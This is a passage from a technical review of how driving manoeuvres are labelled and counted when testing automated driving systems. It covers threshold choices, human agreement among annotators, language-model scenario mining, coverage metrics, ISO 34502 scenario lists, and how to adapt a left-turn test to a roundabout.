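The paper's example does not quite fit the speed thresholds. It describes a car that starts at a slow 14 mph and reaches medium speed at 22 mph, but 22 mph is 9.8 m/s, which is still slow. The thresholds can't be in miles per hour, because 14 mph would then already be medium. They are almost certainly in metres per second, since the limits then come to 37 and 88 km/h. The example is probably off by about 1 mph.

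The oncoming car in the left turn brakes at 1.3 m/s² for four seconds and loses 37% of its speed. Because its braking is below the deceleration threshold of 1.37 m/s², TAP would label it "maintain medium speed" and, after 2.9 s, "maintain slow speed".

| Rule | What counts as slowing down | The oncoming car |
|---|---|---|
| *Data Limitations* | Braking at 0.4 m/s² | Braking |
| Bao and colleagues, whole segments | Losing at least 10 km/h | Decelerating |
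| Bao and colleagues, labels for training a video model | Braking at more than 0.5 m/s² for at least 1 s | Decelerating |
| TAP | Braking at 1.37 m/s² or more | Maintaining speed |

The high threshold probably comes from the objective. Cars spend most of their time at accelerations close to zero, so the middle group has to be wide before it is as varied as the groups on either side.

### How one threshold changes the count

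Harder and Behl ran the optimisation from three starting points and kept the result with the lowest J. They report that all three runs converged to similar values. The speed thresholds were nearly identical, but the deceleration thresholds were 1.24, 1.32 and 1.37 m/s². The oncoming car would count as decelerating under the first of these and as maintaining its speed under the other two.

To see how much this could matter, imagine a collection of 1,000 slow-downs, each at a steady rate of at least 0.5 m/s². The rates might be spread evenly up to 3 m/s² or, more realistically, gentle braking might be much more common than hard braking. The last column of the table models the second case with an exponential distribution that has an average rate of 1 m/s².

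| Deceleration threshold | Labelled "decelerate" if rates are evenly spread | Labelled "decelerate" if most braking is gentle |
|---|---|---|
| 0.4 m/s² | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| 1.24 m/s² (first run) | 706 | 230 |
| 1.32 m/s² (second run) | 672 | 194 |
| 1.37 m/s² (third run) | 651 | 175 |

The drivers do the same thing in every row. If most braking is gentle, the third run finds 24% fewer decelerating cars than the first, and less than a fifth of the number found with a threshold of 0.4 m/s².

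Certad, Tschernuth and Olaverri-Monreal (2023), in *Extraction of Road Users' Behavior From Realistic Data*, measured braking in nearly three hours of drone recordings from a university campus in Aachen, where the speed limit is 50 km/h. In 328 cases of one vehicle driving ahead of another, the vehicle in front never braked harder than 2.01 m/s². TAP's threshold is more than two-thirds of that, so it would probably miss much of the ordinary slowing down on that campus.

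Some direct evidence also comes from *Annotation of Car Trajectories based on Driving Patterns* (Moosavi, Omidvar-Tehrani and colleagues, 2017), which made two final sets of labels for the same 50 car journeys. The strict set counted any speed change of at least 5 mph, and the relaxed set required at least 10 mph. The relaxed set had about half as many segments per journey, but not all of the difference comes from the speed threshold, because the relaxed set also ignored actions inside longer ones and required changes of heading to last longer.

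A count of actions is hard to interpret without the threshold used to label them. Storing the braking rate with each label would let a tester apply a different threshold later.

### Testing the pipeline against distance measures

Harder and Behl tested TAP by finding the nearest other trajectory to each of the 25,889 trajectories, according to two standard measures. Average displacement error is the distance between two vehicles' positions at each moment, averaged over time. Dynamic time warping also compares positions but can stretch or compress time, so a slow turn can match a quicker one.

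The nearest trajectory by average displacement error had a different TAP label in 7,924 cases (30.6%). With dynamic time warping, this happened in 6,246 cases (24.1%). Harder and Behl present these figures as 30% and 24% greater precision for TAP.

The comparison is partly circular. Waymo's data set has no action labels, so TAP's own labels determine which trajectories count as similar. TAP retrieves only trajectories with identical labels, so it can't be wrong by this standard. A distance measure fails if it picks a nearly identical trajectory on the other side of a threshold. In one of the paper's examples, the match found by dynamic time warping counts as a failure partly because the car doesn't accelerate quite hard enough for the label "accelerate". Another 395 trajectories have a label that no other trajectory shares, so neither distance measure could have succeeded with them.

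The figures show that labels and distances often disagree, and sometimes the labels are clearly better. In another example, both distance measures return cars that go straight when the original car turns. To find out how often the labels are better, someone would have to ask people to judge pairs of trajectories without seeing the labels or distances.

TAP's advantage in speed is easier to accept, though it applies only once the labels exist. TAP then made 1,000 comparisons in 3 ms, against 302 ms for average displacement error and 2,096 ms for dynamic time warping. Creating the labels took another 3,828 ms, which brought TAP's total to 3,831 ms, but a computer has to do that only once.

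### Checking lane changes against video

A better test compares the computer's labels with what people see. In *Evaluating the Quality of Lane Change Event Detection*, Geurts, Hogema and colleagues (2022) did this for lane changes on Dutch roads. A camera in the car measured the distance to the lane markings on each side ten times per second. When the car crosses the left marking, the measured distance on that side shrinks almost to zero and then jumps, because the camera starts to measure the next marking. The algorithm looks for this jump and then searches up to 10 s before and after it for the start and end of the lane change.

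Geurts and colleagues tuned the algorithm by hand, one parameter at a time, on an hour of motorway driving in dry daylight. Annotators had found 52 lane changes in the video. Tuning reduced the number of missed lane changes from one to none and the number of false alarms from four to one, which raised the F1 score from 0.954 to 0.991. F1 combines the share of detections that are correct with the share of real events detected, and 1 is perfect. The tuned algorithm then found all 31 lane changes in two other motorway trips, with no false alarms.

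The main test covered about six hours on motorways and two and a half hours on trunk roads, by day and night and in dry and wet weather. Performance was significantly worse in every trunk-road condition than in any motorway condition. Most of the additional errors were false alarms. Trunk roads can have narrower markings, and the camera's confidence in its measurements was lower there. If the camera loses a marking and picks up another, the measured distance to the marking jumps much as it does in a lane change.

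Rain had a less consistent effect. It made detection significantly worse on motorways by day. The paper also reports a significant difference on trunk roads at night, but with p-values of up to 0.085, above its own limit of 0.05. Someone who used this algorithm to compare lane-change rates on the two types of road would partly be measuring the quality of the road markings.

The scores also depend on a generous matching rule. A detection counted as correct if its midpoint was less than 7 s before or after the moment the annotator had marked. Earlier studies allowed 1 to 5 s, but Geurts and colleagues chose 7 s because it gave the best score. The resulting 14 s window is about twice as long as a typical lane change. The test shows that the algorithm can count lane changes on a motorway, but it gives little evidence about their timing, which a tester would need to know to rebuild the manoeuvre.

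Lüttner and colleagues found that the best detection rule depends on the kind of error in the data. They compared a rule based on the car's distance from the lane centre with one based on peaks in its sideways speed. Random noise badly affected the speed-based rule, while a constant offset in position did more harm to the distance-based rule. They used the speed-based rule for their aerial recordings, where the camera's viewing angle can make a tall vehicle appear about a metre to the side of its true position.

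Lane changes lasted an average of 6.87 s when measured from inside a car and 6.73 s when measured from the air. At these durations, TAP may miss lane changes on motorways. If a car moves 3.5 m sideways in 6.87 s at the average speed of 32.5 m/s, and the driver steers smoothly, the yaw rate peaks at about 0.014 rad/s. This is half of TAP's lowest threshold, so TAP would label the motion "straight". It would label the same lane change as two turns only if the car were travelling below about 60 km/h.

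### How well people agree

Human labels are the usual standard for judging a program that labels actions, but people disagree with each other, especially about where an action starts and ends. Moosavi and colleagues gave each of their 50 journeys to two of seven annotators, who marked the boundaries between actions on a map and on graphs of speed and heading. Their disagreement was large even when boundaries up to 200 m apart counted as the same. Most of the driving was on motorways, where a car covers 200 m in about 7 s.

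Moosavi and colleagues also tried a simple rule-based program, which found about six times as many slow-downs as speed-ups. The human labels had roughly equal numbers of each. A car that slows down usually has to speed up again, so a large imbalance is an easily checked warning that something is wrong with the rules.

People agree more on what happened than on when it happened. For *AgenticConflictLens* (2026), annotators looked for conflicts between road users in traffic videos. Before discussion, they agreed on the type of conflict in 88.7% of cases and on which road users were involved in 93.4%. But the times they gave differed by a median of 1.3 s for the start of a conflict and 1.6 s for the end. Errors of that size would greatly change the measured duration of the oncoming car's braking, which lasts only 4 s.

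Sudden events are easier to time. Three annotators for *DriveStreamBench* (2026) marked when a traffic light changed, and their times matched in every comparison. They also marked when a car in front started to move, and those times matched in 96.7% of comparisons under the stricter of two tolerances.

Two other studies report much higher agreement, but neither asked people to label the recordings independently from scratch. In *Toward Driving Scene Understanding* (2018), which presents a large set of driving videos, an outside annotator and an in-house expert agreed on 98% of driver-behaviour labels in ten sessions. The outside annotator worked from two earlier sets of labels, which would have removed many of the doubtful cases. Bao and colleagues had reviewers check a sample of their final labels against the video. The reviewers accepted 268 of 271 steering labels and all 272 speed labels,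 but they could see each label as they judged it, and people tend to accept a plausible answer.

A human check is still useful for harder cases in the same data, such as telling nudges from lane borrowing. Bao and colleagues first separated the two by whether the car had moved 1.5 m sideways, but when they watched the 27 candidate nudges in the test set, 14 turned out to be lane borrowing.

### Labelling with language models

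Since 2025, researchers have used language models to find actions in recorded traffic that match a written description, a task called scenario mining. In *RefAV*, Davidson, Ramanan and Peri (2025) published 10,000 descriptions for 1,000 short recordings from the Argoverse 2 data set. One describes a vehicle turning left through the ego vehicle's path in the rain. The system has to find the right road user and exactly when the description applies, or report that there is no match.

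The paper's best method uses a fixed vocabulary of 28 small functions for actions and relations, such as turning, accelerating and changing lane. A language model combines these functions into a short program, which then runs on the recorded trajectories. The method scored 50.1 out of 100 on a measure of how well it finds and follows the right road user at the right times. Using the image-and-text model CLIP to match images with the description scored 17.2 on the same trajectories. With perfect trajectories, the program method scored 64.8, so tracking errors explain only part of the shortfall.

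The program method had an advantage because Davidson and colleagues generated most of the descriptions by combining the same 28 functions, although they checked the results by hand. When generating the descriptions, the language model often reversed a relation, so that a request for bicycles in front of a car became a search for cars in front of a bicycle.

Results from a June 2026 competition on the same recordings show how much wording matters. Cao, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *AutoMine Solution for AV2 2026 Scenario Mining Challenge*, let a language model rephrase each description but forbade it to replace "braking" with "slowing" or "stopped" with "parked". They also had the model test its programs on real recordings and correct them, because some had thresholds so strict that they found nothing.

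Their largest improvement came from judging motion over several moments instead of one and adding functions that analyze the camera images. These changes raised the score on the validation data from 24.0 to 31.5. Their final entry scored 36.4 on the test data, and the winner scored 38.5. These scores cannot be compared with those from 2025, because a plain version of the program method now scores only about 22.

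Cao and colleagues were the most accurate at deciding whether a described event was happening at a given moment, with a balanced accuracy of 77.2%, compared with 50% for guessing. That is good enough to suggest recordings for a person to check, but a count based on such labels would contain many errors. *Claude Code-Driving Scenario Mining for the Argoverse 2 Challenge* (Deng, Xue and colleagues, 2026) added a quality check. A coding agent wrote the programs, and only those with a balanced accuracy above 80% on recordings with known answers became examples for later ones.

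Another approach uses simple rules wherever they work and a model for the rest. *DriveMA* (2026) takes all its speed labels from fixed rules. It also uses rules for steering labels where possible, adding a model only when the answer depends on what the road looks like.

Bao and colleagues trained a model to label the ego vehicle's actions from video alone, and it had trouble with the same kinds of action. Its average precision, out of 100, was 99.6 for left turns and 97.8 for decelerating, but only 48.8 for branching off to the right. It labelled 34% of those branches as lane changes and 44% of left lane borrowings as nudges. They also tried using a recognition model to help label lane-level actions in recordings without a map, but only 50 to 60% of the labels they spot-checked were correct. Their minimum was 80%, so they left those labels out of the data set.

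## Counting what the tests cover

With a closed list of actions, testers can tick off those in their test set and see which are missing. Counting is simple, but deciding what to count is harder, and labelling errors carry over into the totals.

### Four kinds of coverage

When the oncoming car in the left turn is described with the four actions accelerate, decelerate, keep speed and stop, there are 16 possible sequences of two actions. Three make no sense because a stopped car can't stop again, decelerate or keep its speed, so 13 remain.

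Suppose a test set contains five of the 13 sequences: keeping speed throughout, keeping speed and then decelerating, keeping speed and then accelerating, decelerating and then keeping speed, and decelerating to a stop. Suppose 900 out of 1,000 oncoming cars at real junctions followed one of these five. In the tests, the cars brake at 1.0 to 1.5 m/s², while the logical scenario allows 0.5 to 3 m/s².

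| What the tester counts | In the example | Coverage |
|---|---|---|
| Actions | 4 of 4 | 100% |
| Combinations of actions | 5 of 13 | 38% |
| Share of real traffic | 900 of 1,000 cars | 90% |
| Parameter values within "decelerate" | 0.5 of a range of 2.5 m/s² | 20% |

A developer could truthfully call any of these figures "coverage", but improving one may hardly change another. In the video data of Bao and colleagues, keeping to a straight lane and nudging to the right each make up 6% of the listed steering actions, but the first accounts for 52% of the segments and the second for about 0.01%.

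The percentage also depends on what the tester leaves out of the total. *Generating Safety-Critical Driving Scenarios from Role-Typed Signal Temporal Logic Specifications* (Zeng, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) describes a generator that produced at least one valid scenario for 11 of 16 types of pre-crash situation, or 69%. The total of 16 excludes types that the public data could not represent. A type counts as covered whether the generator produced one valid scenario or hundreds.

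### How quickly combinations multiply

SDL has 33 manoeuvre identifiers, so one road user that goes through three phases can follow 33 × 33 × 33 = 35,937 sequences. A second road user with the same choices brings the total to 35,937², or about 1.29 billion. At one test per second, a single simulator would need 41 years to run them all.

Many of these combinations are impossible, and rules can exclude them. For example, if a collision ends a road user's part in the scenario, "collide" can only come last, which leaves 32 × 32 × 33 = 33,792 sequences for one road user, only 6% fewer than before. A full set of rules can remove far more, as in the catalogue of Hartjen and colleagues, but someone has to check each rule. If a rule wrongly excludes a situation that does occur, the coverage percentage goes up and the situation is missing from the list of gaps.

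A thousand simulators could work through 1.29 billion tests in about two weeks, so the number alone is not prohibitive. The larger problem is that these sequences contain no speeds, distances or braking rates. An example in the Japan Automobile Manufacturers Association's *Automated Driving Safety Evaluation Framework Ver4.0* (2026) shows how many tests fit under one label. A car cuts in from the right, and the tester varies five quantities in steps:

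- ten speeds for the ego vehicle
- ten speeds for the other car
- 19 rates of acceleration or braking during the lane change
- five durations
- three values for the time to collision, which is how long the cars would take to collide if neither changed speed

Multiplying these gives 28,500 concrete scenarios for a single kind of cut-in.

### Testing every pair

Software testers have long faced the same problem with program settings, and one of their solutions is pairwise testing. They assume that most failures need only one or two particular conditions, so they make sure that every pair of values from different settings occurs together in at least one test, rather than running every combination.

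A test with two road users and three phases each has six slots, and each slot can hold any of 33 identifiers. Any two slots therefore have 33 × 33 = 1,089 possible pairs. Each test covers only one pair for those two slots, so the tester needs at least 1,089 tests to cover every pair. That is less than a millionth of the 1.29 billion ways to fill all six slots.

For one road user with three phases, testers can easily reach this minimum. They can number the identifiers from 0 to 32 and run every combination of the first two phases. The number for the third phase is the sum of the first two, minus 33 if the sum is 33 or more. Any two phases then determine the remaining one, so each pair occurs exactly once. With more slots, testers usually let software search for a small set, which may be somewhat larger than the minimum. Impossible combinations complicate the search, because a test that nobody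 can run may be the only one containing a pair that does occur in traffic.

The same method works for parameters. The cut-in example has 28,500 combinations. Its two longest lists have 19 and 10 values, so covering every pair of values takes at least 190 tests.

Pairwise testing does not guarantee that a given combination of three conditions is tested. Three slots have 35,937 possible combinations, and 1,089 tests can cover at most 3% of them. In the left turn, for example, a dangerous situation could depend on three conditions: an oncoming car turns right into the side road, a second car approaches hidden behind it, and the second car then drives straight across the ego vehicle's path. A pairwise set includes a test for any two of these conditions but may include none for all three. The fatal Tesla crash of 2016 also required several factors to coincide.

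Kang, Guo and colleagues (2022), in *ECSAS*, compared three ways of choosing parameter values for a simulated five-step overtaking manoeuvre: random sampling, pairwise testing (which covers all pairs of selected values), and a learning program that chose each step's values based on the previous ones. They report that the collision rate with the program was 76.86% higher than with random sampling and 75.21% higher than with pairwise testing. Pairwise testing therefore caused collisions only slightly more often than random sampling.

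This comparison favours the learning program, which was rewarded for collisions, whereas pairwise testing aims for variety. Kang and colleagues note that the program tends to settle on one region of values, so it may find many versions of the same crash. In their experiment, the cars also collided within the first three steps, so the values chosen for the last two had no effect. A tester should therefore count only the pairs that occurred during the run, since a test plan can include pairs that the cars never reach.

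### Counting only what can get in the way

Another way to shorten the list is to include only situations in which another road user could obstruct the ego vehicle. Japanese car manufacturers took this approach for motorways, and their work became the basis of ISO 34502. ISO (2022) published the standard in November 2022 for limited-access highways. It combines three kinds of road section, two ego behaviours and four behaviours of another vehicle, which gives 3 × 2 × 4 = 24 traffic disturbances:

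| Road section | Ego vehicle | Cut-in | Cut-out | Acceleration | Deceleration |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Main road | Keeps lane | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 |
| Main road | Changes lane | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 |
| Merge zone | Keeps lane | 9 | 10 | 11 | 12 |
| Merge zone | Changes lane | 13 | 14 | 15 | 16 |
| Exit zone | Keeps lane | 17 | 18 | 19 | 20 |
| Exit zone | Changes lane | 21 | 22 | 23 | 24 |

"Acceleration" here means that a car behind is dangerously fast, and "deceleration" means that a car ahead is dangerously slow. The table leaves out harmless cases, such as a car ahead that speeds up. Most entries involve two vehicles, but in number 2 the car ahead of the ego vehicle changes lane and reveals a third, slower one.

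The Japanese framework has since grown, and its March 2026 version has 58 combinations for vehicles, with 16 for ordinary stretches of road, 12 for merges, 12 for branches and 18 for intersections. The numbering has also changed, so number 4 is now a cut-in. Another eight scenarios cover pedestrians who are already in the ego vehicle's path or move into it. The Japan Automobile Manufacturers Association argues that a list derived from roads and possible movements is finite from the start, while one derived from recordings can only be as complete as the recordings. It then checks for omissions using German, American and Japanese accident data. Those accidents mostly involve human drivers, so the check may miss situations that are difficult only for an ADS.

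In *Temporal Logic Formalisation of ISO 34502 Critical Scenarios*, Reimann, Bray and colleagues (2024) checked the motorway table against real traffic. They translated all 24 entries into formulas that a computer can apply to recorded positions, and tested seven of them on the German recordings in *The highD Dataset*. They could not test the others because the recordings have no merge or exit zones and the program could not handle the three-vehicle entry.

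They counted two vehicles as in danger if the vehicles were too close both along the road and sideways. The safe distance along the road is the gap that lets the rear driver react and brake in time if the car in front brakes as hard as it can. With their settings, this distance is about 48 m for two cars at 100 km/h.

Read strictly, the standard's descriptions missed many of the dangerous cases. "Deceleration" means that the other car is slower than the ego vehicle, so a car ahead that starts out faster and then brakes hard doesn't qualify. When Reimann and colleagues counted any braking car as decelerating and relaxed the rules on relative position in a similar way, the descriptions covered over 96% of the cases. The researchers also found the table unsuitable for sorting cases into types, because it is meant to catch every disturbance. Adding up the totals for each entry might therefore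 count some events twice.

Babikian, Ficsor and colleagues (2024), in *Automated and Complete Generation of Traffic Scenarios at Road Junctions*, count junction scenarios by checking whether two paths overlap. A T-junction with one lane in each direction allows six movements, because a car can arrive on any of three roads and leave on either of the other two. The ego vehicle and one other car therefore have 6 × 6 = 36 combinations of movements, and their paths overlap in 24 of them. If the ego vehicle turns left into the side road, as in the running example, its path overlaps with five of the other car's six movements, all except the right turn out of the side road.

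With three cars, Babikian and colleagues keep a combination only if both other cars' paths overlap the ego vehicle's, which leaves 102 of 216 combinations at the same junction. Their program lists every such combination for any junction and number of cars, then works out exact paths and timings that would lead to a collision if nobody reacted. They ran tests of this kind on a learned driving system at two junctions and found that the share of runs with unsafe behaviour grew as they added cars.

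The list is complete only under the method's assumptions that each car makes a single movement through the junction and stays within its expected path. It therefore has no entry for a driver who begins to turn and then changes their mind. The method also excludes combinations of movements whose paths don't overlap, treating them as harmless, although a car that turns too wide could still hit another one.

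Lists based on two vehicles also miss people and cars hidden behind something else. A French report, *Driving scenarios for safety demonstration of automated systems*, finds that the scenarios in the EU regulation mostly involve the ego vehicle and one other road user. It recommends adding vehicles that hide the other road user or block the ego vehicle's manoeuvre.

### Estimating what nobody has seen yet

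Lists of possible combinations don't show how much of real traffic is missing from a collection. *A Needle in a Haystack* (Weber, Thiem and Konigorski, 2021) uses the standard method of sorting scenarios by whether they are known or unknown and safe or unsafe. Testers can work through the known unsafe scenarios, but they also need evidence that few unknown unsafe ones remain.

In 1953, the statistician I. J. Good published a method, based on an idea of Alan Turing's, for estimating the chance that the next item sampled belongs to a new type. The estimate is N₁/N, where N is the sample size and N₁ is the number of items whose type occurs exactly once in the sample.

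In the data for *Trajectory-to-Action Pipeline (TAP)*, 395 of 25,889 trajectories have a sequence of labels that occurs nowhere else:

chance that the next sequence is new ≈ 395 / 25,889 ≈ 1.5%

Of the 25,889 trajectories, 395 have a sequence that no other trajectory shares, or about 1.5%. If the next trajectory comes from the same kind of traffic, its chance of having a new sequence should be about the same. By this estimate, the sequences already in the data account for about 98.5% of that traffic.

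The method assumes that the trajectories are independent draws, but they come from only 492 scenes, with about 53 vehicles in each. Cars in the same scene wait at the same lights and drive around the same obstacles. If three of them swerve around a parked van and get the same rare label sequence, none of the three counts as unique, even though the sequence may occur in no other scene.

The 1.5% figure is therefore probably too low for a car in a new scene. A better check would remove one whole scene at a time and count the trajectories whose sequence occurs in no other scene. The result could not be lower than 1.5%, because it would include all 395 unique trajectories as well as groups like the three swerving cars.

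Correlation also makes the estimate less certain. If the correlation between vehicles in the same scene were 0.1, the 25,889 trajectories would contain about as much information as 4,200 independent ones. Labelling errors may push the estimate the other way, because a flickering label can make an ordinary trajectory look unique. One of the unique trajectories that Harder and Behl show has five steering labels and three speed labels within nine seconds.

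Even 1.5% is a lot for a vehicle that meets hundreds of others every day. The data contain an average of 0.8 unique trajectories per scene. The estimate doesn't show how many different sequences are missing or whether any are dangerous, and it doesn't apply to a city where people drive differently.

A scenario database can have gaps because the recordings lack something relevant or because the labelling program misses something in them. In 2024, de Gelder and colleagues at TNO proposed metrics that measure how fully the collected scenarios cover the relevant parts of both the ODD and the driving data. A database built only from dry-motorway recordings might include every event in them and still contain no rain. If the recordings do include rain but the labelling program skips it, the tester needs a better program, because more driving won't fill the gap.

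Testers can also group recordings without using named actions. In *Clustering of the Scenario Space for the Assessment of Automated Driving* (2020), Kerber, Wagner and colleagues compared motorway scenarios by the movements of the ego vehicle and up to eight vehicles around it, then grouped similar scenarios together. They did not have to decide in advance which actions mattered, although they still selected the scenarios by looking for lane changes. Testers can count the resulting groups, but new recordings may change the boundaries between them, which makes it hard to compare coverage from one year to the next.

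### Danger under a covered label

A test set can include every action and every combination and still miss the dangerous cases, because one label covers many different motions. In the left turn, one test of "decelerate" would count as covering that action whether the oncoming driver brakes early or late.

Test results for Autoware.Universe, an open-source ADS, show how easily this could happen. In *Behavioral Safety Assessment towards Large-scale Deployment of Autonomous Vehicles, Part II*, Liu, Wang and colleagues (2026) tested it in simulation on 14 basic driving skills. It failed eight, including the unprotected left turn, but only 2.56% of its left turns ended in a collision. That matches 7 collisions in 273 runs (91 test cases, each run three times). A single run would have had a 97% chance of ending without a collision, and a tester would need about 116 independent runs for a 95% chance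 of seeing at least one.

Liu and colleagues found the failures because they divided each skill into bands of difficulty. For a car that cuts in, they varied its distance and relative speed and calculated how hard the ego vehicle would have to brake to avoid a collision. They then compared the required braking with human braking in 11,701 recorded cut-ins.

| Band | Share of human drivers who braked at least this hard | Tested |
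|---|---|---|
| Trivial | More than 80% | No |
| Low risk | 10 to 80% | Yes |
| Medium risk | 1 to 10% | Yes |
| High risk | Less than 1% | Yes, most densely |
| Infeasible | None | No |

The Japanese framework bases its parameter values on how often they occur. It estimates the probability of each combination from recorded traffic and keeps those above a threshold that society might accept as "reasonably foreseeable". For cut-ins, the gap and the relative speed are correlated, so the framework estimates them together. Treating them separately would give some combinations the wrong probability. A good test set probably needs both this method, which keeps testers from spending time on situations that rarely happen, and the risk bands, which ensure that difficult situations are included.

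Bands don't remove the need for enough runs. Autoware passed the cut-in test with no collisions in 36 cases, or 108 runs. If its true collision rate had been 2.56%, the rate at which it failed the left turn, it would still have had about a 6% chance of having no collisions in 108 independent runs. So the pass is only modest evidence that it handles cut-ins better than left turns.

Label coverage is still a good way to find gaps in a set of tests, even though full coverage doesn't prove safety. Without a list of labels, testers could run a thousand tests without noticing that none included an oncoming car that brakes. A passed test shows only that the ADS handled one version of an action, so testers can also divide each label into bands and report the number of runs in each.

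Testers can also search beyond the list. Liu and colleagues found failures they hadn't known about, such as unexpected stops at certain roundabouts, by running a second test in which the ADS made whole trips through simulated traffic. ISO's published contents list for ISO 34502 also includes an annex on random testing within set limits to find unknown critical scenarios.

Dividing each of the 58 vehicle combinations in the Japanese framework into three risk bands would give 174 groups of tests. If the ADS completes 300 independent runs in a group without a failure, the tester can be 95% confident that its failure rate there is below about 1%. Testing every group this way would take 52,200 runs, which is manageable in simulation. But the result applies only to the kinds of motion the tests include. In the cut-in tests of Liu and colleagues, the other car always changes lane at constant speed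 along a smooth curve, so no number of runs would show how the ADS copes with a driver who brakes while changing lane.

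## Reusing actions across junction types

A city has far more junctions than a test team can record. The team would need far fewer recordings if it could reuse an action recorded at one T-junction, such as an oncoming car braking, at a crossroads, at a roundabout or in a country that drives on the left.

An action such as "follow the lane and decelerate" contains no coordinates, so a simulator can apply it to any lane, although the triggers and parameters attached to the action may still contain some. A trajectory can't be reused this way. If the oncoming car's straight path in a left-turn test were moved to a roundabout, it would run across the central island.

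In *Maneuver-based Resimulation of Driving Scenarios based on Real Driving Data*, Montanari, Stadler and colleagues (2021) converted test drives into sequences of actions with parameters, and they report little loss of precision when reproducing the original drives. A tool based on their method, which Knezevic presents in *OSC-Generator*, exports the same recording as either actions or trajectories so that users can compare the two. But replaying a drive on its own road is easier than moving it to another. According to Neis and Beyerer, some actions in the 2021 study start at absolute positions or fixed times. An absolute position has to be changed for every new road, and drivers don't start manoeuvres at preset times. Neis and Beyerer found only three papers that rebuild recorded scenarios from manoeuvres.

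An action's parameters can also be specific to one road. Hartjen and colleagues describe an oncoming car's right turn with 13 numbers. Twelve give the positions and speeds of four control points that shape the curve. The last is the ego vehicle's distance from the junction when the turn starts. That distance can be used at any junction, but the control points fit only the junction on Volkswagen's factory grounds where the researchers measured them.

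### Yaw rate and lanes

*Trajectory-to-Action Pipeline (TAP)* recognises turns by yaw rate, with a lowest threshold of 0.0283 rad/s. On a bend, a car's yaw rate is its speed divided by the bend's radius. TAP therefore labels a car travelling at 15 m/s as turning on any bend with a radius below about 530 m (15 / 0.0283). Under de Gelder and Op den Camp's lane-relative definition, the same car is going straight if it keeps to its lane.

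The two definitions differ even more on a roundabout. A car circling at 6 m/s on a 15 m radius has a constant yaw rate of 0.4 rad/s. That is more than twice TAP's threshold for an "aggressive" turn, although the driver is only following the lane. Where traffic drives on the right, a driver entering the roundabout also steers right and then left, which appears to fit TAP's definition of a merge.

With a map, a program can subtract the yaw rate that the lane itself requires:

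yaw rate relative to the lane = measured yaw rate − v / R

Here v is the car's speed and R is the lane's radius, which is positive for left bends. The circling car gets 0.4 − 6/15 = 0, so TAP's threshold would now label it "straight". However, the program needs accurate lane shapes to calculate this.

Learned models also benefit from information about the road's shape. *Boundary-Guided Trajectory Prediction for Road Aware and Physically Feasible Autonomous Driving* (2025) tested models on recorded scenes with bends and ripples added to the roads. An existing prediction model put at least one point off the road in 66% of its trajectories, compared with 1.0% for a model guided by the road's boundaries.

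If the definition of going straight depends only on lanes, a car turning left at a junction can count as going straight, because maps often include a connecting lane for each turn and the car stays in it. De Gelder and Op den Camp avoid this with a separate "turning" tag that applies only at junctions. The annotator then has to know where the junction is and which paths through it are turns.

Hartjen and colleagues classify a car as crossing a junction if its heading changes by less than a threshold between entering and leaving, and as turning otherwise. They say that the threshold should be modified for different junctions. If it were 45° everywhere, a car that stayed on a main road bending by 50° at a junction would count as turning, and a car that took a side road forking off at 40° would count as crossing.

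It is probably safer to define actions by the arms where a vehicle enters and leaves the junction. *PhaseShift* (Ranjan, Kumik and colleagues, 2026) groups vehicle tracks this way and computes one typical path for each pair of arms. This works for junctions of any shape, but the method has to leave out movements that too few vehicles made.

### Moving the left turn to a roundabout

At a crossroads, the left turn needs little change. The oncoming car arrives from the opposite arm, brakes and drives straight on, so all its labels still apply, and the tester only has to locate the new crossing point. The example also works at a staggered junction, where two side roads join the main road from opposite sides a short distance apart, because both cars start on the main road. The actions of a car going from one side road to the other are harder to reuse. At a crossroads it drives straight over in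 one action, but at a staggered junction it needs three, because it has to turn onto the main road, follow it briefly and turn off again.

Reusing actions at a roundabout takes more work because the tester has to map the roles, choose the new lanes, make the triggers relative, rescale the speeds and durations, and check that the result is plausible.

Suppose a roundabout replaces the T-junction. The ego vehicle arrives from the south and will leave by the side road to the west, while the oncoming car travels from north to south. Traffic drives on the right, so it circulates anticlockwise, and cars on the ring have priority over entering cars.

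If the tester keeps both routes, the oncoming car leaves the ring just before the ego vehicle's entry and doesn't get in its way there. The two paths meet at the northern arm, where the ego vehicle is already on the ring and has priority. The new test would therefore check how the ego vehicle copes with a car that might fail to give way, whereas the original checked whether the ego vehicle would wait when it should.

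To keep the roles the same, the tester needs a car that has priority when the ego vehicle is about to enter the roundabout, such as one from the side road that passes the southern arm on its way north. The ego vehicle must again either go first or wait. *STEP* (2025) extracts such decisions from recordings of German roundabouts to test prediction models. *Video2Track* (2026) automates a similar search by taking an interaction from a video and looking for a place on a proving ground where the road topology, lane connections, manoeuvres and type of interaction all match.

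Next, the tester replaces the oncoming car's lane on the main road with the lane around the ring, from the western arm to the northern one. Software can work out the exact path. Rahmani, Calvert and van Arem ran one framework at both intersections and roundabouts in *Decentralized Modeling of Vehicular Maneuvers and Interactions at Urban Junctions* (2025). It uses a planner that searches for a drivable path through the junction and a controller that adjusts steering and acceleration to avoid other vehicles.

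The trigger in the left turn is already relative, because it is set at 50 m from the crossing point. *Traffic Scenario Orchestration from Language via Constraint Satisfaction* (Rong, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) uses triggers of this kind for both vehicles. In one example, a car starts to brake when it and the ego vehicle are each a given distance from the point where their paths conflict.

The trigger distance still has to change. If the ring has a radius of 15 m and the western and southern arms are a quarter of the ring apart, only 23.6 m of ring lies between them. A car 50 m from the conflict point would still be on the side road, 26 m before the ring, where it has to give way itself. At the T-junction, the car would have needed about 3.6 s to reach the conflict point without braking. The new trigger distance is 21.4 m, which a car covers in that time at 6 m/s, and it places the trigger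 just after the car has joined the ring.

The speed has to fall because a car driving at 14 m/s on a 15 m radius would need a sideways acceleration of 14² / 15 ≈ 13 m/s², more than ordinary tyres can provide. At 6 m/s, it needs 2.4 m/s². The tester then has several ways to adapt the braking:

| What the tester keeps from the T-junction | Braking | Speed afterwards | Time to reach the conflict point |
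|---|---|---|---|
| Braking rate and duration | 1.3 m/s² for 4 s | 0.8 m/s | 13.8 s |
| Braking rate and share of speed lost (37%) | 1.3 m/s² for 1.7 s | 3.8 m/s | 5.2 s |
| Duration and share of speed lost | 0.56 m/s² for 4 s | 3.8 m/s | 4.5 s |

Copying the original parameters brings the car almost to a standstill and gives the ego vehicle plenty of time to enter. The parameters in the last row keep the original timing, 4.5 s with braking and 3.6 s without, so they are the best choice for testing the same decision. However, they slow the car by only 8 km/h, and Bao and colleagues' rule for whole segments requires at least 10 km/h, so a program that labels the finished test by that rule won't detect the deceleration the tester included.

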